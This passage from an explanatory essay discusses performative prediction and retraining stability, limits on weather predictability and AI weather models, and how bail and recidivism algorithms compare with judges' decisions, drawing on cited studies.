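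The argument from 1954 can fail if the reaction has a jump. Suppose a health ministry closes schools whenever the forecast chance of an epidemic is 50% or more, that closing them always prevents the epidemic, and that otherwise the epidemic always comes. Any forecast of 50% or more then prevents the epidemic, and any lower forecast lets it happen, so no published chance can be correct. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

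According to *Performative Power in Science*, the size of these effects depends on how relevant a prediction is to people, how many it reaches, and how many believe and act on it. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a survey experiment, found that voters moved towards parties that were gaining in the polls and found no sympathy for parties that were losing. Voters like these would raise the invented candidate's share, and with a reaction of the same size in that direction, the correct forecast would be 57.1%. Rankings seem to matter in real elections too. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Pons and Tricaud examined 22,557 French elections and found that published rankings of candidates affected both voters' choices and candidates' decisions.

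By the same reasoning, people's reactions to the predictions can't explain the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge and the Dutch births contest, because the teams made those predictions after the outcomes had happened. When an agency puts a model into use, people can react to its predictions.

### When retraining settles

An organisation that uses a model usually retrains it on recent data, which reflect decisions the model influenced. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed what happens as this cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a bank charges risky borrowers a high interest rate, and the high rate makes them more likely to default.

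An adapted version of their arithmetic shows the effect on the scores. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are a riskier type, 70% of whom would default on standard terms, and half are a safer type, 30% of whom would. The bank sets terms according to its forecast, and each point the forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true chance of default by a fifth of a point. If the bank forecasts 70% for the riskier type, 74% default. It retrains its model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75% for the riskier type and, by symmetry, at 25% for the safer type.

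| | Forecast for riskier type | Riskier type who default | Brier score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms for everyone | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.16 |
| Retraining has settled | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Lowest possible Brier score | 83% | 77% | 0.183 | 0.27 |

R² rises from 0.16 to 0.25 because the bank has made the riskier borrowers default more often, and events closer to certainty are easier to predict. The bank has learned nothing more about its borrowers. In the last row, the forecast of 83% is too high, since 77% default, but it pushes the two groups' default rates so far apart that the overall score improves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which changes people so that they fit the model better. A bank could tell learning from steering by offering standard terms to a few randomly chosen borrowers of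 each type and counting how many default.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other available model would. The model in the middle row is stable, so retraining returns the same model. The model in the last row is what they call performatively optimal, meaning it has the smallest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. An organisation can check for stability by collecting data after launch, fitting a new model to it and seeing whether the new model does better on that data. A model that passes this check can still be a poor one, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

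The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which retraining settles. Let ε measure how far the population's data shift for a given change in the model's parameters. Let γ measure how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best ones, and let β limit how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process settles if

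ε < γ/β

People's reaction has to be weak compared with how strongly the data favour one best model. In the invented bank example, each retraining shrinks the distance to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues showed that removing any one of the conditions can make retraining fail. The theorem also requires the error to be bowl-shaped in the parameters, which isn't true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) later proved convergence for them under a different assumption about how the data shift.

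Decisions with a cut-off violate the condition on ε. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a pupil (Farina and Perdomo, 2026, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*). The invented ministry has the same problem. If it bases each year's forecast on the previous year alone, it will alternate between forecasting an epidemic with certainty and forecasting none, and be wrong every year. Even when the reaction is smooth, if it is strong, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

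Farina and Perdomo prove that an organisation can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random from a series of successive models. The series must come from a no-regret method, meaning one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For many common measures of error, fitting each new model to the entire record, not only the latest data, is such a method. The random mixture is then nearly stable however people react. If the ministry did this, its forecasts would approach 50%, and an epidemic would come in about half the years. No single figure would have scored much better on that record. But the ministry could also forecast an epidemic every year, be wrong every year, and never have one, so accuracy is a poor measure of success for a forecast meant to prevent something.

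### Opponents and traders

Some people study a forecasting rule to beat it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who try to look safer by altering what they can, such as the number of open credit lines, but can't alter their age. In the simulation, these changes don't affect whether an applicant repays. A variable becomes less useful for prediction the more easily people can manipulate it, and their theorem implies that retraining can keep up if the manipulation is limited. A lender can look for manipulation by checking whether the easily altered variables have become less predictive since launch while age has not.

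Traders in a market react faster. If enough of them believe a forecast that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy today and the price rises today. They also learn from each other. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, describing work by the economist Roy Radner, traders who see an unexpected price infer that somebody knows more than they do. They then revise their expectations, which changes plans and outcomes again. The same can happen when some of the traders are AI systems, as on prediction markets.

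*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) describes a model economy in which people bet on an event whose probability depends on public opinion. In the model, people disagree forever even though everyone learns from what happens, and successful bold bets produce large differences in wealth. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the term for cases in finance that are worse than an ordinary misfit between model and market, because using the model makes the market behave less as the model describes.

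When a trading rule that worked on past prices fails in use, traders may have reacted to it, or it may never have worked. A false pattern can come from data leakage or from a researcher trying many rules and keeping a lucky one. Prices from between the end of the researcher's data and the rule's publication help separate these explanations. If the rule already fails on those prices, the pattern was probably false. If it works until publication and then fades, a reaction is more likely.

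In a conflict, each side tries to be unpredictable to the other. Morgenstern's illustration was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty, with each man trying to guess where the other will leave the train. Whatever Holmes concludes, Moriarty can reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so Holmes should do something else, and so on without end. The blog Uneasy Money recounts that Morgenstern changed his view after working with John von Neumann on game theory. If the stakes are specified, each man has a best set of odds and should choose his stop at random according to them. Uneasy Money describes this solution as less straightforward than Morgenstern came to believe.

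In an invented example, an attacker can strike a northern crossing, worth 2, or a southern one, worth 1, and the defender can guard only one. An attack on a guarded crossing gains nothing. If the attacker always chose the north, the defender would always guard it. The attacker does best by striking north a third of the time and south two-thirds, because the expected gain is then 2/3 whichever crossing the defender guards. A forecaster who knew the stakes, and knew that both sides reasoned perfectly, could do no better than forecast those odds. Forecasting a 67% chance of a southern attack would give an expected Brier score of 0.22, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

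Unlike ideal gamblers, real commanders may fall into patterns when they try to act randomly, and fuel, roads and weather limit what they can do. Forecasting errors from these sources are a matter of difficulty, and better information can reduce them. Before the commander decides, nobody can know where the attack will come. Once he has signed the order, an intelligence service that obtains a copy has little left to forecast.

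## Comparing social outcomes with the weather

Weather forecasts have improved for a century even though the atmosphere is a chaotic system. In *Pre-read for Wednesday, February 21*, a note for his Princeton course, Salganik (2024) calls this an amazing scientific success and wonders whether something similar could happen in parts of sociology. The weather also gives reason for pessimism, because most meteorologists think a particular day's weather can never be forecast much more than two weeks ahead.

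### How errors grow

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and that estimate is always slightly wrong. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown from e to E. The forecast then lasts

T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

If errors double every two days, making the starting estimate 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, but with enough precision a forecast can reach any horizon. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of chaos, which has only three equations, behaves this way.

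In 1969 Lorenz made the more pessimistic proposal that some systems have a finite forecast horizon, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). This is because the atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, from cyclones down to clouds and the small whirls inside them, and forecasts of smaller eddies go wrong faster.

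The standard theory of turbulence shows how much faster. Large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy at a steady rate, ε. The typical speed u inside an eddy of size ℓ can depend only on ℓ and ε, and the units match only if u is proportional to (εℓ)^(1/3), as *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) explains. The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed:

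τ = ℓ/u ∝ ℓ^(2/3)

An error that has spoiled the forecast for eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil it for eddies twice as large. Halving the size multiplies this delay by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* adds up the delays as a geometric series. If the delay for the largest eddies is τ_L, the total is

τ_L × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ_L / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ_L

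For example, suppose the largest delay is five days. The forecast lasts about 10 days with perfect knowledge of every eddy down to an eighth of the largest size, and 13.4 days with perfect knowledge down to a thousandth. Measuring everything smaller than that, down to the scale of a butterfly, would add about three hours.

### Where the two weeks come from

Whether the total is finite depends on how the flow's energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (which is higher for smaller eddies) is proportional to k^(−n), Lorenz's delay is proportional to k^((n−3)/2), according to *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024). For n = 5/3, the delay is therefore proportional to the 2/3 power of eddy size. For n = 3, the delay is the same at every size, so each halving of eddy size adds the same amount of time and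 the total has no limit.

In the real atmosphere, energy follows the steep n = 3 slope for features larger than about 400 km and the shallower 5/3 slope for smaller ones. Critics of Lorenz's 1969 model object mainly to its treatment of these slopes. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses two-dimensional equations and reaches the opposite conclusion to Lorenz's, finding that interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. These objections weaken Lorenz's estimate of the prediction horizon more than his basic idea, since the shallower slope still holds for small eddies.

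Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report, written before Lorenz arrived at the same figure, by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks, so the limit assumes that a forecast becomes useless once its starting error has grown that much. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate, and that the first estimates came from very crude models.

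Estimates from later models differ somewhat. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), a physics-based model has a limit of 12 to 13 days. Other work that Vonich and Hakim cite puts it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some random errors, extends skill to about 23 days. The estimates differ partly because studies define the limit differently. Selz and Craig count a forecast as useless once the disagreement between near-identical runs reaches 25% of its maximum, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

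### Why forecasts improved all the same

For most of the past century, forecasters were far from such a limit. Even now, Selz and Craig find that reducing the starting error improves forecasts at a constant rate until the error is about a tenth of its present size. Below that, further reductions help less and less.

Scientists also had the equations needed to forecast the weather by about 1900, before they could put them to use. Lewis Richardson tried in the 1910s, but he had too few measurements of the starting state, especially high in the atmosphere, and he calculated by hand more slowly than the weather changed. Salganik recounts that by about 2000 a leading forecasting computer had roughly ten billion times the power of ENIAC, which was used around 1950.

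Measurement and models improved as well. In *Living with the butterfly effect*, Buizza credits the progress of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual benchmark, to better modelling of processes such as convection, finer grids, the inclusion of the ocean, and more accurate starting conditions. Forecasters could tell which changes helped because they could compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. They judge models by skill, which is how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline, such as the usual weather for that date. Salganik's example is that nobody can skilfully forecast Princeton's weather on 4 July months ahead, though "hot" would be fairly accurate.

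The other advance was to forecast the uncertainty. Forecasters typically run an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The more the runs spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is. Palmer explains that aid agencies now set a threshold probability for extreme weather and send in food, medicine and shelter when the forecast passes it. Before ensembles, they typically waited until the disaster had happened.

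### What AI weather models have achieved

AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes from about 40 years of past records. Given the current state, a network estimates the state 6 to 24 hours later, then repeats the step from its own estimate to forecast further ahead. In its summary of the field, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones on forecasts up to 10 days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Forecasting centres now use them in daily operations.

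Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI models have recently begun to rival physics-based ones in forecasts about a month ahead. They also report that AI models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from the training data. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, AI models forecast the track realistically for the first few days but forecast its intensity poorly. A small additional model applied to the same forecasts recovered much of the skill in predicting intensity.

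Lorenz considered forecasting the weather by finding a past day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next, but he concluded that such days would take impractically long to recur. A later estimate put the data needed at 10^30 years. Neural networks can forecast with 40 years of data because they learn from similar events in other regions and from general patterns of change, so they don't need a past day that matches today across the whole globe.

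A similar count, of possible combinations of survey answers, supported the claim that learning error is large in the Fragile Families Challenge. Weather forecasting shows that counting combinations can greatly exaggerate how much data a good method needs. But it doesn't show that a good method exists for predicting children's lives, and very different methods did about equally well in the contests described earlier.

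### The dispute over the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, to challenge the limit. They ran it from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a past date, compared the forecast with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020.

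After ten days, the tuned forecasts had 86% less squared error than the untuned ones, and the error fell by at least 77% in each of the 732 forecasts. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers tuned over 32 days. Those forecasts remained better than chance for 33 days and practically useful for 27.5 days. By the common standard, a forecast is useful if its departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

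The researchers had to know the future weather to find these starting states, so nobody could have issued the forecasts. They argue only that if some starting state within the usual margin of measurement error leads to a good 30-day forecast, the large-scale atmosphere must be at least that predictable.

That inference is weak if the changes also compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting states to another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, that model's error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. An earlier test on a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models. But the two models take in different information, which may explain some of the gap. The average correction also had a plausible physical pattern, a stronger tropical circulation.

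The researchers' own follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), is more damaging. They left the starting state unchanged and instead tuned the model's internal weights for each forecast, testing 36 starting times.

| What the researchers tuned with hindsight | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
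| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model, separately for each day | 87% |

Tuning the starting state removes about as much error as tuning the model, so we can't tell from the improvement which was wrong. The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit on prediction, and they ask where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

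Selz and Craig question whether AI models can settle how far ahead weather can be predicted. They ran six AI models and ICON, a physics-based model, from initial states that differed by a thousandth of today's usual starting error. In ICON's most detailed version, the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in stormy areas, then spread to larger weather systems. None of the AI models reproduced this butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences did not grow quickly at first, which would imply that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, including GraphCast, the early growth was numerical noise, and in two of these it disappeared when the researchers switched from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor.

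Selz and Craig therefore trust the conventional models more on this question, though they see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms daily forecasts, whose starting errors are far larger. Vonich and Hakim reply that their tuned forecasts matched the real atmosphere, so perhaps small-scale errors affect large weather systems less than theory assumes, and the AI models are right to omit the fast error growth. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some independent support for the importance of large scales. In two winter storms, most of the starting error was at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts. This evidence is more relevant to present forecasts than to the final limit.

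In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to forecast the weather and an identical one to work out the previous day's weather from today's. The forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5. Backcasting should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy small differences over time, so small errors grow rapidly when the process is reversed.

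They trace both the successful backcasts and the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data, which omit small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at wide time intervals forecast well, could run backwards and had no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at short intervals, errors grew rapidly, much as in the butterfly effect. These networks could not run backwards successfully, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. A network trained on coarse data seems to learn the average effect of small eddies without the fast-growing errors they cause.

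Pangu-Weather fits the same pattern. Its version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its version with a one-hour step for 2.0 days. Only the one-hour version showed butterfly-like error growth. Part of the drop may come from running a network 24 times as often, since each run adds some error. Still, the experiments on the simplified system make coarse data a good explanation. An AI model's long forecast horizon therefore doesn't by itself show that the atmosphere is predictable for that long, because the model may have learned a smoother system than the real one.

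### Forecasting without hindsight

Vonich and Hakim have no method for finding their tuned starting states in real time. They also tried adding the average of all 732 corrections to every starting state, which any forecaster could do once the average is known. This reduced the error over 30 days by 1–2%. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the average came from the same year as the test.

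Forecasters can gain more from slowly changing parts of the system, such as sea temperature, soil moisture and broad tropical patterns. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) therefore trains a model to predict large, slow features two weeks to two months ahead, without reconstructing every detail of the weather map. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained another model on it to make a long-range forecast in a single step. Once adapted to real conditions, that model forecast about as well as ECMWF's system for these lead times.

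Another example is the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical weather that moves slowly east and influences storms and heatwaves elsewhere. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports that an AI tool that corrects forecasts from three operational systems extended their skillful range by 2 to 8 days. These forecasts predict a broad pattern rather than the rain in one town on one afternoon, as longer-range forecasts usually have to.

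### Five differences from social outcomes

Weather forecasters have known equations to work from, so when Richardson's attempt failed, he could see that he lacked measurements and computing power. A low score for predicting children's grades doesn't show researchers what is missing. Salganik asks what would happen if the International Monetary Fund tried the approach of AI weather models on the world economy. Beucler and colleagues point out that those models still depend on physics-based ones for their training records and, usually, for their starting states, because physics fills in the weather where there were no instruments. Researchers had no comparable laws for filling the many gaps in the Fragile Families data.

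Weather models start from a state that can be measured. GraphCast's smaller version uses six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 heights, plus a few at the surface. The list comes from physics, and instruments can measure these quantities almost anywhere. Nobody has a comparable list for predicting how a child's life will go. The Fragile Families survey, for example, left out the neighbour and grandparents who mattered to Lola.

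Weather offers more repeated trials than social outcomes do. GraphCast learned from the years 1979 to 2015, which contain about 54,000 global weather states at one every six hours. The same physical laws apply everywhere, so a model can learn from storms over one ocean to forecast storms over another. Poverty, by contrast, was much more predictable in the United States than in four other countries, so a rule learned in one society may not transfer. Forecasters can also check a ten-day forecast after ten days, whereas the grades were predicted six years ahead.

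A forecast doesn't change a storm's course, but it may change how voters, borrowers and traders behave. The number of deaths in a storm is also a social outcome, and an accurate warning can lower it.

Researchers can estimate a ceiling on weather prediction by running a physics-based model twice from nearly identical states and measuring how long the runs stay alike. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) describes the result as an upper bound on what we can possibly predict, because it leaves out errors in the model and ordinary errors in the starting state. The estimate is reliable only if the model is realistic. The simulated ceiling for Dutch births rests on the same idea, but nobody has a realistic enough model of grades or evictions to use this method.

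### Where the contrast breaks down

The dispute over the two-week limit shows that people can disagree about a limit even when it can be computed. Palmer also stresses that predictability depends on the state of the atmosphere, so forecasts can reach further ahead on some days than on others. The predictability of social outcomes varies in a similar way, and a person's age at death is far harder to predict at 30 than during a final illness.

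Some social totals are also much easier to predict than tomorrow's rain. The Dutch registers that PreFer used covered nearly 6 million people, about 15% of whom had a child within three years. If each person had an independent 15% chance, about 900,000 would be expected to have a child, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 900, or 0.1%. The real margin is somewhat wider because partners have children together. But among the individuals the best model predicted would have a child, about 45% did not.

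The closest equivalent in the atmosphere is climate, the average of weather over many days and places. Both kinds of average depend on conditions staying much the same. If a recession lowered everyone's chance of having a child from 15% to 14%, the total would fall by about 60,000, more than 60 times the margin due to individual luck. Accurate forecasts in ordinary years may also involve little skill, if repeating the last figure does nearly as well. The total could still help a ministry plan school places, though not help a midwife decide which couples to visit.

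## Comparing the algorithm with the judge, caseworker or simple rule it replaces

A judge at a bail hearing either releases the defendant until the trial or sets conditions that may keep him in jail, and both choices depend on a guess about what he would do if he were free. If the court drops an inaccurate risk score, the judge still has to guess, but without it. The strongest defence of predictive tools is that a weak model may be worth using if officials predict even worse. Whether any forecast should decide a person's liberty is a separate question.

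Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on courts in *Man and Machine*. They distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions, for example if they ignore it.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical formulas for seventy years. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl found that simple formulas usually predicted as well as clinicians or better, even though a clinician can know everything the formula uses and more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference in symbols. A formula predicts from recorded facts X, such as age and past convictions. A judge's prediction depends on X, on unrecorded facts U, such as signs of remorse, and on noise ε, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. If she weighs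 X no better than the formula does, she can predict more accurately only if U improves her predictions more than ε worsens them.

The older evidence favouring structured tools for predicting crime was weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues re-examined the systematic reviews that had favoured these tools. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many had not measured anyone's predictions and used official decisions instead. A parole board can refuse release for reasons other than risk, so its decisions are a poor test of its forecasts.

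*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgment. The studies included 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgment did, even after the researchers accounted for the studies' flaws.

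The tools are still not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and a review of sentencing tools in which the larger studies found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a child whom a caseworker has placed in foster care can't come to harm at home. The officials' decisions therefore determine which outcomes a researcher can see, a problem known as selective labels. Salganik and Narayanan give the example of colleges, which learn the grades only of the students they admitted.

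In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical files, 50 are calm at the hearing and 50 are drunk, which the file does not record. The judge jails the drunk defendants and releases the calm ones, 10 of whom (20%) miss their court date. A model trained on these records will assign a 20% risk to everyone with such a file, and a check on the released defendants will show perfect calibration.

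Suppose the drunk defendants would have missed court 60% of the time. Releasing all 100 defendants would then lead to 40 missed court dates, twice as many as the model predicts, and the judge was right to treat the two groups differently. If the drunk defendants would instead have missed court 20% of the time, like the sober defendants, the model is correct and the judge jailed 50 people for no good reason. The court's records are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the judge or the model is the better forecaster.

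### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of this problem in their study of New York bail decisions. They trained boosted trees on past cases and relied on the roughly random assignment of cases to judges, who therefore see similar defendants but differ in how many they release.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released. They use the algorithm's ranking to pick the ten riskiest and count them as jailed. If six of those ten missed court, that leaves 80 people released, of whom 12 missed court. The strict judge also released 80, but 15 of them missed court, so the algorithm did better at choosing whom to jail.

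The method doesn't need outcomes for jailed defendants, but it tests an algorithm applied after a lenient judge has already jailed ten people for reasons that may not be in the data. It can't show what those ten would have done if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated decisions based on the algorithm's predictions for the court system as a whole. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here chiefly means failure to appear in court, the outcome New York judges have to predict, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Judges may also care about violence or racial inequality, so an algorithm could reduce missed court dates while doing worse on another outcome they value. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions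 in every category of crime, including violent crime, with smaller racial disparities.

These are large gains for a tool with modest accuracy, but they come from a simulation that re-ranks every defendant, so it has to estimate the risk of people whom no judge released. The gains also don't show that every judge predicts badly. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reports Rambachan's later estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Because that figure is a minimum, it doesn't show whether the other 80% make such mistakes.

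### COMPAS, lay people and two variables

Another test is to have people and a tool predict outcomes for the same recorded cases. Dressel and Farid (2018) did this with COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, listing sex, age, the current charge, and the numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

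Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two variables, which Chicago Booth identifies as age and number of past convictions, and it predicted about as well as COMPAS. They contrasted its two variables with the 137 in COMPAS. Equivant, which makes the software, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. That makes the contrast smaller, but a court could still get much the same accuracy from two facts in the file.

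Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only the most useful facts, and participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, so they could improve. Also, 48% of the defendants had been re-arrested, so someone who expected about half of all defendants to reoffend would be close to the actual rate.

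Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied each of these conditions. This table covers the two Broward County datasets, and its last column follows from the base rate.

| Outcome (base rate) | People, no feedback | People, feedback | COMPAS | Simple regression | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any re-arrest (48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Re-arrest for violence (11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

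The original result held on the original task. For violent crime, people did much worse than the formulas, especially without feedback, because they kept overestimating the risk even after researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Because violence was rare, COMPAS was no more accurate than a rule that never predicts it.

Lin and colleagues therefore also looked at ranking, using data from the LSI-R, an older and widely used risk checklist. Some participants saw ten extra facts about each person, on matters such as work and drinking. In one dataset, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half by LSI-R score included 74%, and the riskiest half by the researchers' own regression included 80%. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly improved the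 participants' ranking.

Judges work in conditions closer to those in which the volunteers did badly. They seldom find out how a case ended, their files are long, and serious crimes are rare. But the volunteers were not judges and never saw a defendant, so the experiment couldn't measure any advantage judges gain from experience or from being in the courtroom. The experiment is better evidence for using a formula than for using a complicated one, since a plain regression matched or beat the established tool in each of the comparisons above.

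### What judges do with a score

In most courts, risk assessment tools only advise the judge. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine factors, mostly about past offending, into risk scores, and a fixed formula then recommends cash bail or release without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the PSA only at randomly chosen hearings.

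Randomisation offers another way round selective labels. A judge can go wrong by releasing someone who then fails to appear, which the court sees, or by imposing bail on someone who would have appeared, which it doesn't. Suppose there are N defendants, of whom c would fail to appear if released. Let F be the number released who failed and T the number released who turned up. Then

wrong decisions = F + (N − c − T)

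Nobody knows c, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the PSA, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one group's wrong decisions from the other's. In an invented example with 100 defendants in each group, a judge without the score releases 70, of whom 20 fail to appear and 50 appear. With the score, she releases 74, of whom 22 fail to appear and 52 appear. The change in wrong decisions is (22 − 20) − (52 − 50) = 0, because she spares two more people needless bail but also releases two more who don't appear.

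The real trial also found no change in the judge's error rate. Her decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she had not seen it and 75.5% when she had. The researchers also tested a large language model. Following either the PSA or the language model in every case would have been worse than her own decisions for failures to appear and violent crime.

This result may be compatible with the New York one, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at the same jailing rate. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided alone, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% and she imposed it in 25.2%. If most defendants would appear in court anyway, a harsher rule makes more mistakes even when it ranks people just as well. The trial therefore shows that the recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions,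 but not necessarily that the scores behind them ranked defendants less accurately than she did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, had suggested that the recommendations were needlessly severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges often override the algorithm. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they compared judges who released different shares of the defendants below a given risk score. If, say, misconduct is 10% for judges who release 80% of this group and 11% for those who release 90%, extending the line gives 12% for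 a judge who releases everyone.

On average, overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, over what the algorithm would have achieved with the same number of releases. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. But 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, so for them U was worth more than ε. They used the recorded facts much as their colleagues did, but used other information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

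Evidence from other professions on overriding tests and guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse employees. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

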